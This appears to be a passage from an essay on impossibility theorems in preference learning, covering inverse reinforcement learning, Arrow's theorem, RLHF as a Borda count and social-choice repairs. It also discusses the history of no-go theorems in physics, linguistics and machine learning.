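| Simulated agent | Exact planner, rationality assumed | Learned planner, some rewards known |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 98% | 87% |
| Gives in to temptation | 96% | 91% |
| Looks only a few steps ahead | 88% | 81% |
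| Overconfident about the odds | 98% | 82% |
| Makes random mistakes | 9% | 91% |
| Gives in to temptation and makes random mistakes | 48% | 99% |

Ignoring these systematic biases did little harm to the inference, but ignoring random mistakes could ruin it almost completely. This fits Skalse and Abate's finding that the model of a perfectly optimal agent is the most fragile of the three standard models, but gives less support to the fear that an unmodelled bias ruins the inference.

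However, the grids may have made biases look less harmful than they are. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner that assumes the agent is rational does well as long as the agent eventually reaches the best square, because the learner then only has to go there and stay. A bias that only changes the agent's route therefore does little harm, but the dieter's bias changes the outcome, since the dieter ends up with a biscuit.

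In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many biases from psychology. Their experiments linked better behavioural models to smaller errors. They also illustrate how a bias can help a learner. A rational agent near a hole moves away from it whatever its preferences, so its move doesn't reveal which of two rewards it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it prefers. A learner that knows the agent is optimistic can infer the preference from this move.

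Later researchers have also used tasks with known goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, recorded real people building houses in Minecraft. But someone copying a blueprint mostly makes mistakes of skill and attention, so these recordings contain little evidence about errors that come from conflicting wants, such as a dieter's lapses.

### Results that would change minds

A proof that IRL passes Skalse's test for hyperbolic discounters, given a believable set of reward functions, would largely meet his standard. Successful experiments probably wouldn't, because he wants guarantees. Even with such a proof, psychologists would have to show that people's wants belong to the set.

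Defenders of IRL should care more about experiments. Researchers could take long records of people whose goals they know and infer those goals under every discount factor that psychologists consider plausible. If the inferred goals stayed much the same, the theorem about discount factors would matter less in practice. If they often reversed, even the narrowed claims would be little help in deciding what to do for someone. Shah and colleagues chose their agents' rewards at random, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what people want, so the averages from their grids can't settle this.

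The hard part of such an experiment is knowing people's goals. If researchers assign the goals, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, they learn only how people carry out instructions. They can instead ask people afterwards what they wanted, but then they have to assume that what people say when calm counts for more than what they choose when tempted. That may well be right, but it is a normative assumption, so the experiment would count as a test of the learner only to people who accept it.

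The same difficulty affects tests of whether language models can infer what people want from the mistakes they make. A model whose answers match those of human judges has learned what people usually assume about one another, including where those assumptions are wrong. A stricter test would give people a goal, tempt or mislead them, and ask the model to identify the goal from what they did. Good results would support the view that the missing assumptions are easy to supply, especially if the model did better than human judges on cases like the donut trips. If the model succeeded only when people stated their goals, that would mainly show that it relies on what people say they want.

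Such a test should also include things that people choose only as a means to something else. A model might correctly classify someone's choice of vegetables as intentional without determining whether to cook more of them or look for healthier ice cream.

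## Whether weaker requirements are worth having when many people's preferences are combined

A designer who accepts an impossibility theorem can still pursue a weaker goal that the theorem doesn't rule out. Amin and Singh did this when they settled for learning a reward function up to its units, and they lost nothing that mattered. Other weakened goals may be too weak to be useful. Theorems about combining many people's preferences are the best place to check this, because economists and computer scientists have been relaxing the theorems' conditions one at a time since the 1950s. These theorems also bear on RLHF, which usually fits one reward model to comparisons from many people who disagree.

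### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the dieter has two flatmates, and the grocery assistant can order only one snack a week for the flat.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter | Apples | Biscuits | Crisps |
| First flatmate | Biscuits | Crisps | Apples |
| Second flatmate | Crisps | Apples | Biscuits |

Two of the three people prefer apples to biscuits, two prefer biscuits to crisps, and two prefer crisps to apples. Whatever the assistant orders, a majority would rather have something else. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, a pattern economists call a Condorcet cycle.

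The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one consistent ranking for the group, whatever the individual rankings are. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
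- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

One way to avoid the problem is to stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of rankings. If the flatmates vote on how many packets of biscuits to buy, each probably has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Majority voting among the three then produces no cycle, and the middle of their three favourite numbers wins. Relaxing the requirement loses nothing when the options have a natural order that everyone recognises, but it doesn't help with apples, biscuits and crisps, which have no such order.

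The economist Amartya Sen looked instead at what information the rule can use. The table above would be the same if biscuits made the second flatmate ill and the others hardly cared which snack they got. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Sen treats such results as showing that rankings contain too little information, and that a reasonable rule also needs to compare one person's gains with another's. If the assistant had everyone's gains on a common scale, it could add them up and always get a consistent ranking, but somebody would have to justify the scale.

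### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Other theorems remain even when that information is available. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside, partly because an AI system may be able to compare people's preferences. He relies instead on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about which populations are better than others. One of them, with invented numbers for welfare, runs as follows:

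1. Start with a thousand people who each have a welfare of 100. Raise them to 101 and add a very large number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make the world worse.
2. Now give everyone a welfare of 3. If enough people were added, this more equal world is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 4. This is better.
4. However, the thousand excellent lives at the start were at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, including these.

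The first three steps imply that the last world is better than the first, and the fourth implies that it isn't. A utility function gives each world one number, so it has to violate at least one of these principles. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people doesn't avoid this, because their choices reflect the same conflict.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions, such as how to share out doctors' time, shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. The theorem doesn't establish this by itself, because a utility function that violates one of the principles is still consistent, and some philosophers are willing to give up a principle. He adds the premise that it would be irresponsible to build in a choice of which principle to give up while people disagree about it.

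His alternative is an uncertain objective. In one version, the system must leave at least two of the four comparisons undecided, because deciding any three would settle the fourth. In the other, the system gives each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step of the cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 100 per cent. With n steps, at least one principle therefore has a probability of at least 1/n of being wrong, which is 25 per cent here.

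Eckersley drops the requirement that the system rank every pair of outcomes. The system then no longer has to treat a contested principle as settled, but it has no instructions for choosing between outcomes it hasn't ranked. It could do nothing, ask someone or choose at random, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives another reason to allow undecided comparisons. Developers usually make people choose one of two answers, even when a person can't compare the two. The same person may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the learner will wrongly model the conflict as irrationality.

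### One policy for every culture

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single policy can satisfy every culture's moral constraints. Each group g labels an action a in a context c as acceptable (M_g(c, a) = 1) or not (M_g(c, a) = 0). A policy is universally aligned if it only takes actions that every group accepts. Habib et al. assume that each group is consistent, that groups disagree, and that the policy must take an action that at least one group accepts.

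Their formal assumption about disagreement is too weak for this conclusion because it requires only that two groups disagree about some action. One group may accept beef and another reject it, but if both accept lentils, the assistant can order lentils. The result requires that no action be acceptable to everyone, and the proof is immediate once that is assumed. They assume it in their proposition by calling the groups irreconcilably disjoint.

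They then relax the goal. Each group scores actions from 0 to 1 and is satisfied if the policy's average score reaches a threshold τ. Suppose each of N groups gives its own favourite action 1 and every other group's favourite ε. A policy that chooses equally often among the favourites scores

ε + (1 − ε)/N

with each group. If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.4, this satisfies three groups exactly. With four, the score falls to 0.325 and nobody is satisfied.

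This relaxation is still useful because it shows how many groups an even split can serve, but the policy doesn't have to divide its actions evenly. With four groups, it could divide them among three groups' favourites, satisfying those groups and failing the fourth. Habib and colleagues attribute the even split to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about voters' incentives to misreport their preferences. When ε is 0, every way of dividing the actions among the favourites gives the same total score, so the only reason to choose the even split is to treat the groups equally.

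A policy can also give different answers to different users, such as suggesting different meals when the context includes the user's religion. This drops the requirement that everyone get the same answer, and works well when the answer affects only the user. It doesn't help a city's planning system, which has to build one road for everyone. Habib and colleagues' argument counts against the promise of one policy that every group accepts, though they call the usual approach to value learning fundamentally flawed. They want institutions that decide openly between groups, and data that record vetoes and sets of acceptable answers.

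### What RLHF does with disagreement

The standard RLHF recipe treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the disagreement is real, the recipe ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

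Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the data as well as it can, each answer y satisfies

average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) = Borda count of y.

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for y. It rises with the reward r_y, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

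Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. Three rank blue first, red second and green third.

| Colour | Preferred to red | Preferred to green | Preferred to blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |
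| Green | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |

Red gets the highest reward, although most people prefer blue to either alternative. Without green, blue would have won. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate Arrow's remaining condition, that the ranking of two options must not depend on the others.

This matters more for a language model than for an election, because nobody draws up a list of the answers people will compare. A model usually generates them, and it may write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Ten versions of green would raise red's average to about 95 per cent and leave blue's at 60. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them, but someone then has to define which answers count as close.

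People can also gain by lying. If the three who favour blue rank red last, blue gets the highest count and wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Nobody then has a reason to lie, but the rule may pass over a compromise that everyone finds acceptable.

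The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. If developers first replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice, they instead get the Copeland rule, which scores each answer by how many others it beats and makes blue the winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons can leave out how much people care. In their example, a chatbot advises students about college, and most users are too well off to need a grant for low-income students. Suppose hearing about the grant is worth −1 to 80 per cent of users, because it wastes their time, and 50 to the rest. Mentioning it is worth 9.2 on average, but 80 per cent of users prefer an answer without it. If hearing about it were worth only 1 to the low-income students, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be identical. So no method can always recover the average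 from comparisons like these, however many it has, because they lack the information Sen described.

### What researchers gave up to repair it

In their position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. They don't assume that the data will settle these questions. Social choice theory gives developers a well-studied set of rules to choose from, but they still have to justify their choice.

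In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the usual training methods can violate even unanimity when the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. For example, a bakery's products might differ in sweetness and freshness, with 60 per cent of customers liking sweet things, 40 per cent disliking them, and all slightly preferring fresher food.

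| Product | Sweetness | Freshness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced bun | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Currant bun | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Older roll | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer roll | 0 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

If every customer compares every pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives sweetness a weight of about 0.34 and freshness about −0.18. It ranks the older roll above the newer one, although every customer prefers the newer. The two buns are similar in sweetness, so separating them takes a large weight on sweetness. That weight makes both buns score too high against the rolls, and the negative weight on freshness lowers their scores again. The rolls differ so little that ranking them wrongly has almost no effect on the quality of the fit.

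Ge and colleagues design a rule based on Copeland's that respects unanimity. If some set of weights can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule also chooses that ranking. To get both properties, they give up training by minimising a penalty for each disagreement. Their analysis assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the reward model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing both requirements.

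Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, gives up the single ranking. It trains a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time, on average. For the three flatmates, it orders each snack a third of the time. For the five people choosing a colour, it always picks blue, because a majority prefers blue to each other colour. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the method settles on one answer exactly when some answer beats every other by a majority. The method doesn't have to break a cycle arbitrarily, but someone who asks the same question twice may get different answers. It also ignores how strongly people hold their preferences when they choose reliably, so it would still leave out the grant.

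How much this can cost depends on how people choose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let utilities range from 0 to 1 and assume each person is Boltzmann-rational with the same β. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average it achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

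(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

No method can guarantee more than about 92 per cent of the best average at a β of 1, or more than about 39 per cent at a β of 5. The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better answer never reveals how much better it is.

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. When β is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. When developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. Gölz and colleagues give up on finding the best policy and instead limit the loss. That limit is reassuring at a β of 1, but at 5 it allows a policy to lose more than half of the available utility.

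Following Sen's advice can do better than any of these rules. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough to learn how preferences are distributed in the population. If half of the raters choose each answer, they may all be indifferent or they may have strong opposite views. Asking each person the same question again helps distinguish these cases, since indifferent people will often change their answer and the others rarely will. Developers can then aim for the highest average, or for an answer that nobody strongly dislikes. This requires them to keep track of who gave which answer.

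Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harm. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so on 13 per cent, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. This caution suits a chatbot that might help a criminal, but it could also make a system avoid anything a minority dislikes.

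None of this refutes RLHF as a method, but the theorems refute the claim that its reward model generally shows what people want on average. They also restrict the method to cases where people mostly agree or where developers are willing to defend the Borda count. Researchers have rebuilt parts of RLHF, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some links between these alternatives and social choice are still at the preprint stage and not settled practice.

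### Why one person is a different problem

These repairs are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep IRL, but they rely on information that IRL lacks. Arrow's rule receives everyone's true rankings and only has to combine them, while Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has to find out what one person wants. Ge and colleagues can check from the rankings whether their rule respects unanimity, but nobody can tell from the dieter's behaviour alone whether an inferred reward function is correct.

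Sen's remedy of adding information is also harder to apply to one person. A second comparison from each rater adds information, but Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is already given everything the dieter would do, so observing more behaviour would add none.

The two problems are most alike when one person has conflicting wants. Armstrong's procedure for adding up the dieter's partial preferences resembles a vote between the dieter while shopping and the dieter beside the open tin. But unlike flatmates, the dieter's wants aren't separate people who can be counted, so someone has to decide how many voters there are and whether a craving should get a vote.

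The repairs also depend on solving part of the single-person problem. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone has the same β. If one rater is more careful than another, a learner that makes this assumption will mistake the first rater's care for strong feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same mathematics for raters who make mistakes and raters who have different needs, since both affect the comparisons through factors the reward model has no data on. A developer will want to discount the mistakes and respect the needs, but when a fifth of raters disagree with the rest, the comparisons alone don't show which is the cause.

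## What happened to other frameworks that met a negative theorem

Arrow's theorem didn't end the study of voting, and negative theorems in physics, linguistics and machine learning also left more open than people first thought. Physicists neglected one line of research for decades, partly because they believed a proof had ruled it out. Other theorems did end something, though usually something narrower than their readers supposed.

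### What a proof leaves open

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides such results into a goal, a set of assumptions about the world, the mathematics that represents those assumptions, and the setting of the proof, such as a particular physical theory. The proof doesn't show which of these to give up. People often give up the goal, because nobody has achieved it yet and everything else looks like established science.

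In the 1960s, particle physicists wanted to unite two kinds of symmetry. Rotating an experiment doesn't change its results, and swapping protons for neutrons hardly changes how the strong nuclear force acts on them. A larger symmetry that mixed the two kinds might have explained why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass. In 1967, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two kinds could not mix, and most work on uniting them stopped.

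Within seven years of the Coleman-Mandula theorem, three groups had mixed spacetime and internal symmetries. Their first papers didn't mention the theorem, because the groups were working on other problems. They used a more general kind of algebra, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. Coleman and Mandula had assumed the older kind without listing it among their conditions. The theorem therefore didn't apply to the new theory, supersymmetry, but that didn't make the theory true, and experiments have yet to find the particles it predicts.

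Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", which show researchers what they could try changing. But most of his examples are theorems that someone got around, so they don't show how often this is possible. His advice also provides no stopping point, since there is always more mathematics to try, though he accepts that a theorem becomes more convincing as attempts to get around it fail.

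### Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory adds further properties that determine each result. In 1932, John von Neumann claimed to have proved that no such theory could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

His proof depends on a rule about averages. If a quantity C is the sum of A and B, then

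average of C = average of A + average of B.

In quantum mechanics, the average of A + B equals the average of A plus the average of B, even when nobody can measure the quantities A and B together. Von Neumann assumed that this also holds for a group of particles that share all their hidden properties. Each quantity would then have the same value for every particle in the group. That value would equal the average, so the values would also have to add up.

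An electron's spin shows that they can't. In suitable units, measuring the spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives 1 or −1. Measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of these two spins gives about 1.41 or −1.41. But two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

The deduction is correct, but a hidden-variable theory doesn't need the assumption. An experimenter measures the sum by turning the apparatus to a diagonal direction, which is a third experiment and not a combination of the other two readings. The results only need to add up on average over many electrons. Grete Hermann made essentially this criticism in 1935. *Grete Hermann* (2008) explains that the proof covers only a very limited class of hidden variables.

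Hardly anyone noticed the gap Hermann had found in von Neumann's proof. According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), physicists generally took the proof as strong support for the Copenhagen interpretation, the standard view of quantum mechanics. In 1952, David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory, reviving an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. Dardashti quotes two physicists who still called von Neumann's answer "rather decisive" in 1963, although Bohm's working example should have settled the matter. John Bell found the same gap without knowing of Hermann's work, published his criticism in 1966, and later called the proof "not merely false but *foolish*".

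People still argue about what von Neumann meant. In *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), Jeffrey Bub argues that Bell misread him and that the proof establishes something important. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) describes a similar view from the 1950s, that a hidden-variable theory is possible but must depart from the mathematical form of quantum mechanics. *Homer nodded* (2018) defends Hermann and Bell's reading. The dispute matters for von Neumann's reputation, but the proof does not rule out hidden variables altogether on either reading.

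Bell also proved a theorem of his own, which did end a framework. Suppose two particles fly apart, and an experimenter at each end measures one with a detector set to one of three angles. Each measurement has two possible results, and whenever both experimenters use the same angle, their results match. If nothing at one end can affect the other, and the particles' properties don't depend on which angles will be chosen, both particles must carry the same predetermined result for each angle. With three angles and only two possible results, at least two angles must share a result. So when the experimenters choose two different angles at random, their results should match at least a third of the time. For suitable angles, quantum mechanics predicts a match only a quarter of the time, and experiments have supported quantum mechanics.

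*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* stresses that this style of argument can rule out entire classes of explanation, including theories nobody has thought of yet. Bell's theorem rules out local theories, in which an event in one place can't instantly affect another. Einstein had hoped for a fuller theory that kept locality, and the theorem defeated that hope. It doesn't rule out Bohm's theory, which isn't local.

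How much the theorem matters still depends on the question. Cuffaro points out that it doesn't stop anyone from building an ordinary computer that reproduces quantum statistics. The computer's parts can send one another messages without making the simulation any worse.

In *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), Federico Laudisa doubts that no-go theorems are worth so much effort. He considers their conditions controversial and thinks the search for such theorems postpones the harder job of saying what quantum mechanics is about. Von Neumann's theorem supports his complaint, but Bell's theorem helps with that job by showing that a successful hidden-variable theory must give up locality or some other assumption that most physicists find natural.

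### Gold's theorem and how children learn to talk

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied a learner that hears the sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner knows which languages are possible. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right language, whatever order the sentences come in, provided each appears at least once. Gold proved that for some sets of possible languages, no learner can always succeed.

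Suppose the sentences of every possible language are laughs. Language 1 has only "ha", language 2 also has "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on. One further language allows laughs of any length. A speaker who wants to fool the learner says "ha" until the learner settles on language 1, then adds "ha ha" until it settles on language 2, and continues in this way.

If the learner ever settles on the unlimited language, the speaker stops adding longer laughs, so the speaker is using one of the limited languages and the learner is wrong. If the learner instead keeps moving up one language at a time, the speaker keeps adding longer laughs forever, so the speaker is using the unlimited language and the learner never settles on it.

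*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) reports a psychologist's remark that Gold's theorem had a "chilling effect" on the field. Many people thought it showed that children must be born knowing something about which languages are possible. Children do learn language, seemingly without anyone telling them which strings of words are not sentences, so something must limit their guesses. LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness* describes innate knowledge as the classical way out of "Gold's paradox".

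Some critics replied that Gold's learner had no biases, or that real children could learn from the absence of certain sentences. Johnson shows that these replies fail, because Gold's theorem covers every learner, including those that prefer simple languages or notice what people don't say. A better reply is that Gold's learner and a child have different tasks.

| | Gold's learner | A child |
|---|---|---|
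| What it hears | Any order of sentences, however perverse | Normal talk |
| Time allowed | Any finite time, with no upper limit | A few years, or about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate |
| Result required | Exactly the right language | The right language or one similar enough |

If the learner also had a deadline, it might fail to identify the right language even from two candidates. For example, two dialects might differ in only one word, which parents avoid for 4.3 million sentences. No child could then be sure of guessing the right dialect by the deadline, but we can learn little from this about how children acquire language, because parents don't talk that way. Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a proof that has never been a problem for people who make calculators.

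Children may still have innate knowledge of language, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than Gold's theorem. The theorem isn't about innateness, so even if it showed that something limits children's guesses, it wouldn't show where the limits come from.

Computer scientists started a field from the theorem by asking which sets of languages are learnable, and from what information. For example, a learner can learn all the laughing languages if the speaker also says which laughs are not sentences. It guesses the unlimited language until it hears that some laugh is too long, then works out the limit from the labelled examples. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys work on learners that are given only sentences of the language.

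### Machine learning without a free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to threaten every kind of learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and tries to predict whether it will be tasty or nasty. There are eight possible sequences of bowls, and 128 possible rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Every rule makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last. Averaged over all the sequences, each rule is therefore right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

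In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for programs that search for the best value of an unknown function. Averaged over all possible functions, a program that looks for the lowest value by moving downhill does no better than one that moves uphill.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Scientists often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, testing each on data it hasn't seen and keeping the best. By his argument, this has no better formal justification than keeping the worst. Scientists continued to keep the best, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, finds it hard to imagine a scientist choosing the worst instead.

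The average gives every sequence the same weight. After two tasty bowls, a third tasty one is as likely as a nasty one, so the earlier mornings don't help predict the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Wolpert says he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend believing in them. But he thinks anyone who prefers one algorithm must give a reason to expect problems that suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must likewise justify the equal weights if he wants to call all algorithms equivalent.

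They accept a weaker conclusion, that no rule for getting from data alone to predictions works well wherever some other rule does. Machine learning can live with this because many of its standard methods don't work from data alone. The user also supplies a set of candidate rules, and the method picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the chosen rule's expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

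√(ln K ÷ 2n),

where K is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. With a thousand of each, the difference is at most about 6 percentage points. With a million candidates it is still only about 8. A method that picks the candidate with the most mistakes has a matching guarantee of ending up close to the worst one. This is a reason to prefer the usual method, whatever the source of the examples.

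The guarantee is of little use if all the candidates are bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that justifying the choice of candidates leads back to the problem of induction.

Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind count cases the learner has already seen, and average over data sets it might have had but didn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that including the seen cases makes little difference in practice. They admit that deep learning fits their account less well, because it is hard to say which part of a deep network is the method and which is the assumption.

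### The perceptron and its critics

The theorems about perceptrons exposed a fault in machines that people were building. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network from the 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

Consider a light on a staircase with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two switches and t the threshold. To predict whether the light is on, the perceptron must satisfy these conditions:

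- With neither switch up, 0 ≤ t.
- With one switch up, w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
- With both switches up, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The middle line implies that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy every line, so training can't find any that work.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They allowed the perceptron to add up the outputs of units that each process a small part of a picture. Such a machine still can't determine in general whether the number of dots in a picture is odd, or whether a figure is in one piece.

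An extra unit solves the staircase problem. It switches on only when both switches are up, and it has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 for the switches and a threshold of 0.5, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. Finding a method to train networks with intermediate layers of such units was harder. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this training problem a "reverse salient", the lagging part that holds back the rest of an advance. Minsky and Papert expected extensions of the perceptron to be "sterile", but they did not prove this.

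In the 1980s, researchers popularised backpropagation, which trains intermediate layers by working out how much each weight contributed to the error. Today's language models are networks with many such layers.

In the popular history, the book killed neural network research for more than a decade. Olazaran disputes this. He argues that the "official" reading, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, came from the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and symbols. This rival approach was gaining money and authority, and the reading helped justify its position. Papert (1988) complains that the standard history makes him a character in a romantic story that resembles a fairy tale.

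The revival gives Olazaran some support. The 1969 theorems were still true in 1988, but researchers no longer saw them as a reason to give up. Better training methods and faster computers explain part of that change, so the revival doesn't show how much the competition for funding mattered.

### Absorbing a refutation without evading it

If a theorem rarely forces anyone to give up a framework, the framework's defenders can keep adjusting their assumptions indefinitely. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when this is reasonable. He described a research programme as a hard core of ideas that its members won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions they will change to save the core. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

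In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where astronomers using Newton's laws expected it to be. They kept the laws and supposed that another planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them supposed that a planet they called Vulcan was the cause. Both suppositions were sensible at the time, but nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

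In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos made a similar distinction for mathematics. One of Euler's formulas says that in a solid with flat faces,

corners − edges + faces = 2.

In Euler's formula for solids, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6, but for a square picture frame it is 16 − 32 + 16, which is 0. A defender of the formula can find the step in the proof that fails for the frame and add it to the theorem as a condition. This is better than declaring that a picture frame isn't a proper solid, a move that Lakatos called monster-barring. The frame has a hole through it, and the proof works only for solids that could be inflated into a ball. The claim is now narrower, but anyone can check whether a new solid meets the condition without first counting its corners.

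Machine learning could have responded to the no-free-lunch theorems in either way. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) says that learning is possible only if we exclude "artificial cases". If "artificial" just meant any case where a favourite method fails, this would be monster-barring. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's response is better because it requires the user to name the candidate rules in advance, and the formula then gives a sufficient number of examples.

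Lakatos thought a person could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme for any length of time, provided they admitted how badly it was doing. In 1975, neural networks had a poor record compared with symbolic AI. Someone who used his standard to choose between them would have judged that record correctly and backed symbolic AI, which later fell behind.

### Four tests

The precedents suggest four tests of whether a theorem ends a framework:

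1. Are the theorem's conditions essential to the framework?
2. Was the goal that it rules out the framework's purpose?
3. Does a useful weaker goal remain?
4. Does a rival escape the same theorem?

| Theorem and its target | Conditions essential? | Goal was the purpose? | Useful weaker goal? | Rival escapes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann on hidden variables | No, individual values needn't add up | Yes | Not needed | Yes, quantum mechanics without them |
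| Bell on local hidden variables | Yes | Yes | Only by giving up locality or another basic assumption | Yes, including Bohm's theory |
| Gold on learning language from experience | No, children hear normal talk | No | Yes, a language close to the parents' | Yes, a learner with fewer possible languages |
| No free lunch on machine learning | No, users can supply assumptions | No | Yes, coming close to the best candidate | No |
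| Minsky and Papert on simple perceptrons | Yes | Partly | Yes, easier sorting tasks | Yes, layered networks and symbolic programs |

Bell's theorem refuted local theories because they can't drop its main condition and remain local, and because it rules out what they were meant to do. The results on simple perceptrons ended the hope that such machines could recognise any pattern, but the machines remained useful for easier tasks.

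The answer to the first test depends on how one describes the framework. The perceptron results were fatal to networks with a single layer of trained weights, but not to neural networks in general. Defenders can save any framework if they can redescribe it after seeing the proof, so a fair test uses the description they gave beforehand. Even then, a condition of the theorem may be hard to notice. Coleman and Mandula listed five conditions, but the one that mattered was in the algebra they took for granted.

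If a negative theorem doesn't apply to a rival framework, researchers can switch to that rival, but it may not be their only alternative. Symbolic programs and layered networks could both do what a simple perceptron couldn't, so the perceptron theorems gave no reason to choose symbolic AI over layered networks. If a theorem applies to every rival, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, it gives no reason to switch.

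The answers also change as people learn more. In 1969, a critic of neural networks could fairly ask how anyone would train the extra layers, and most researchers had no good answer for more than a decade.
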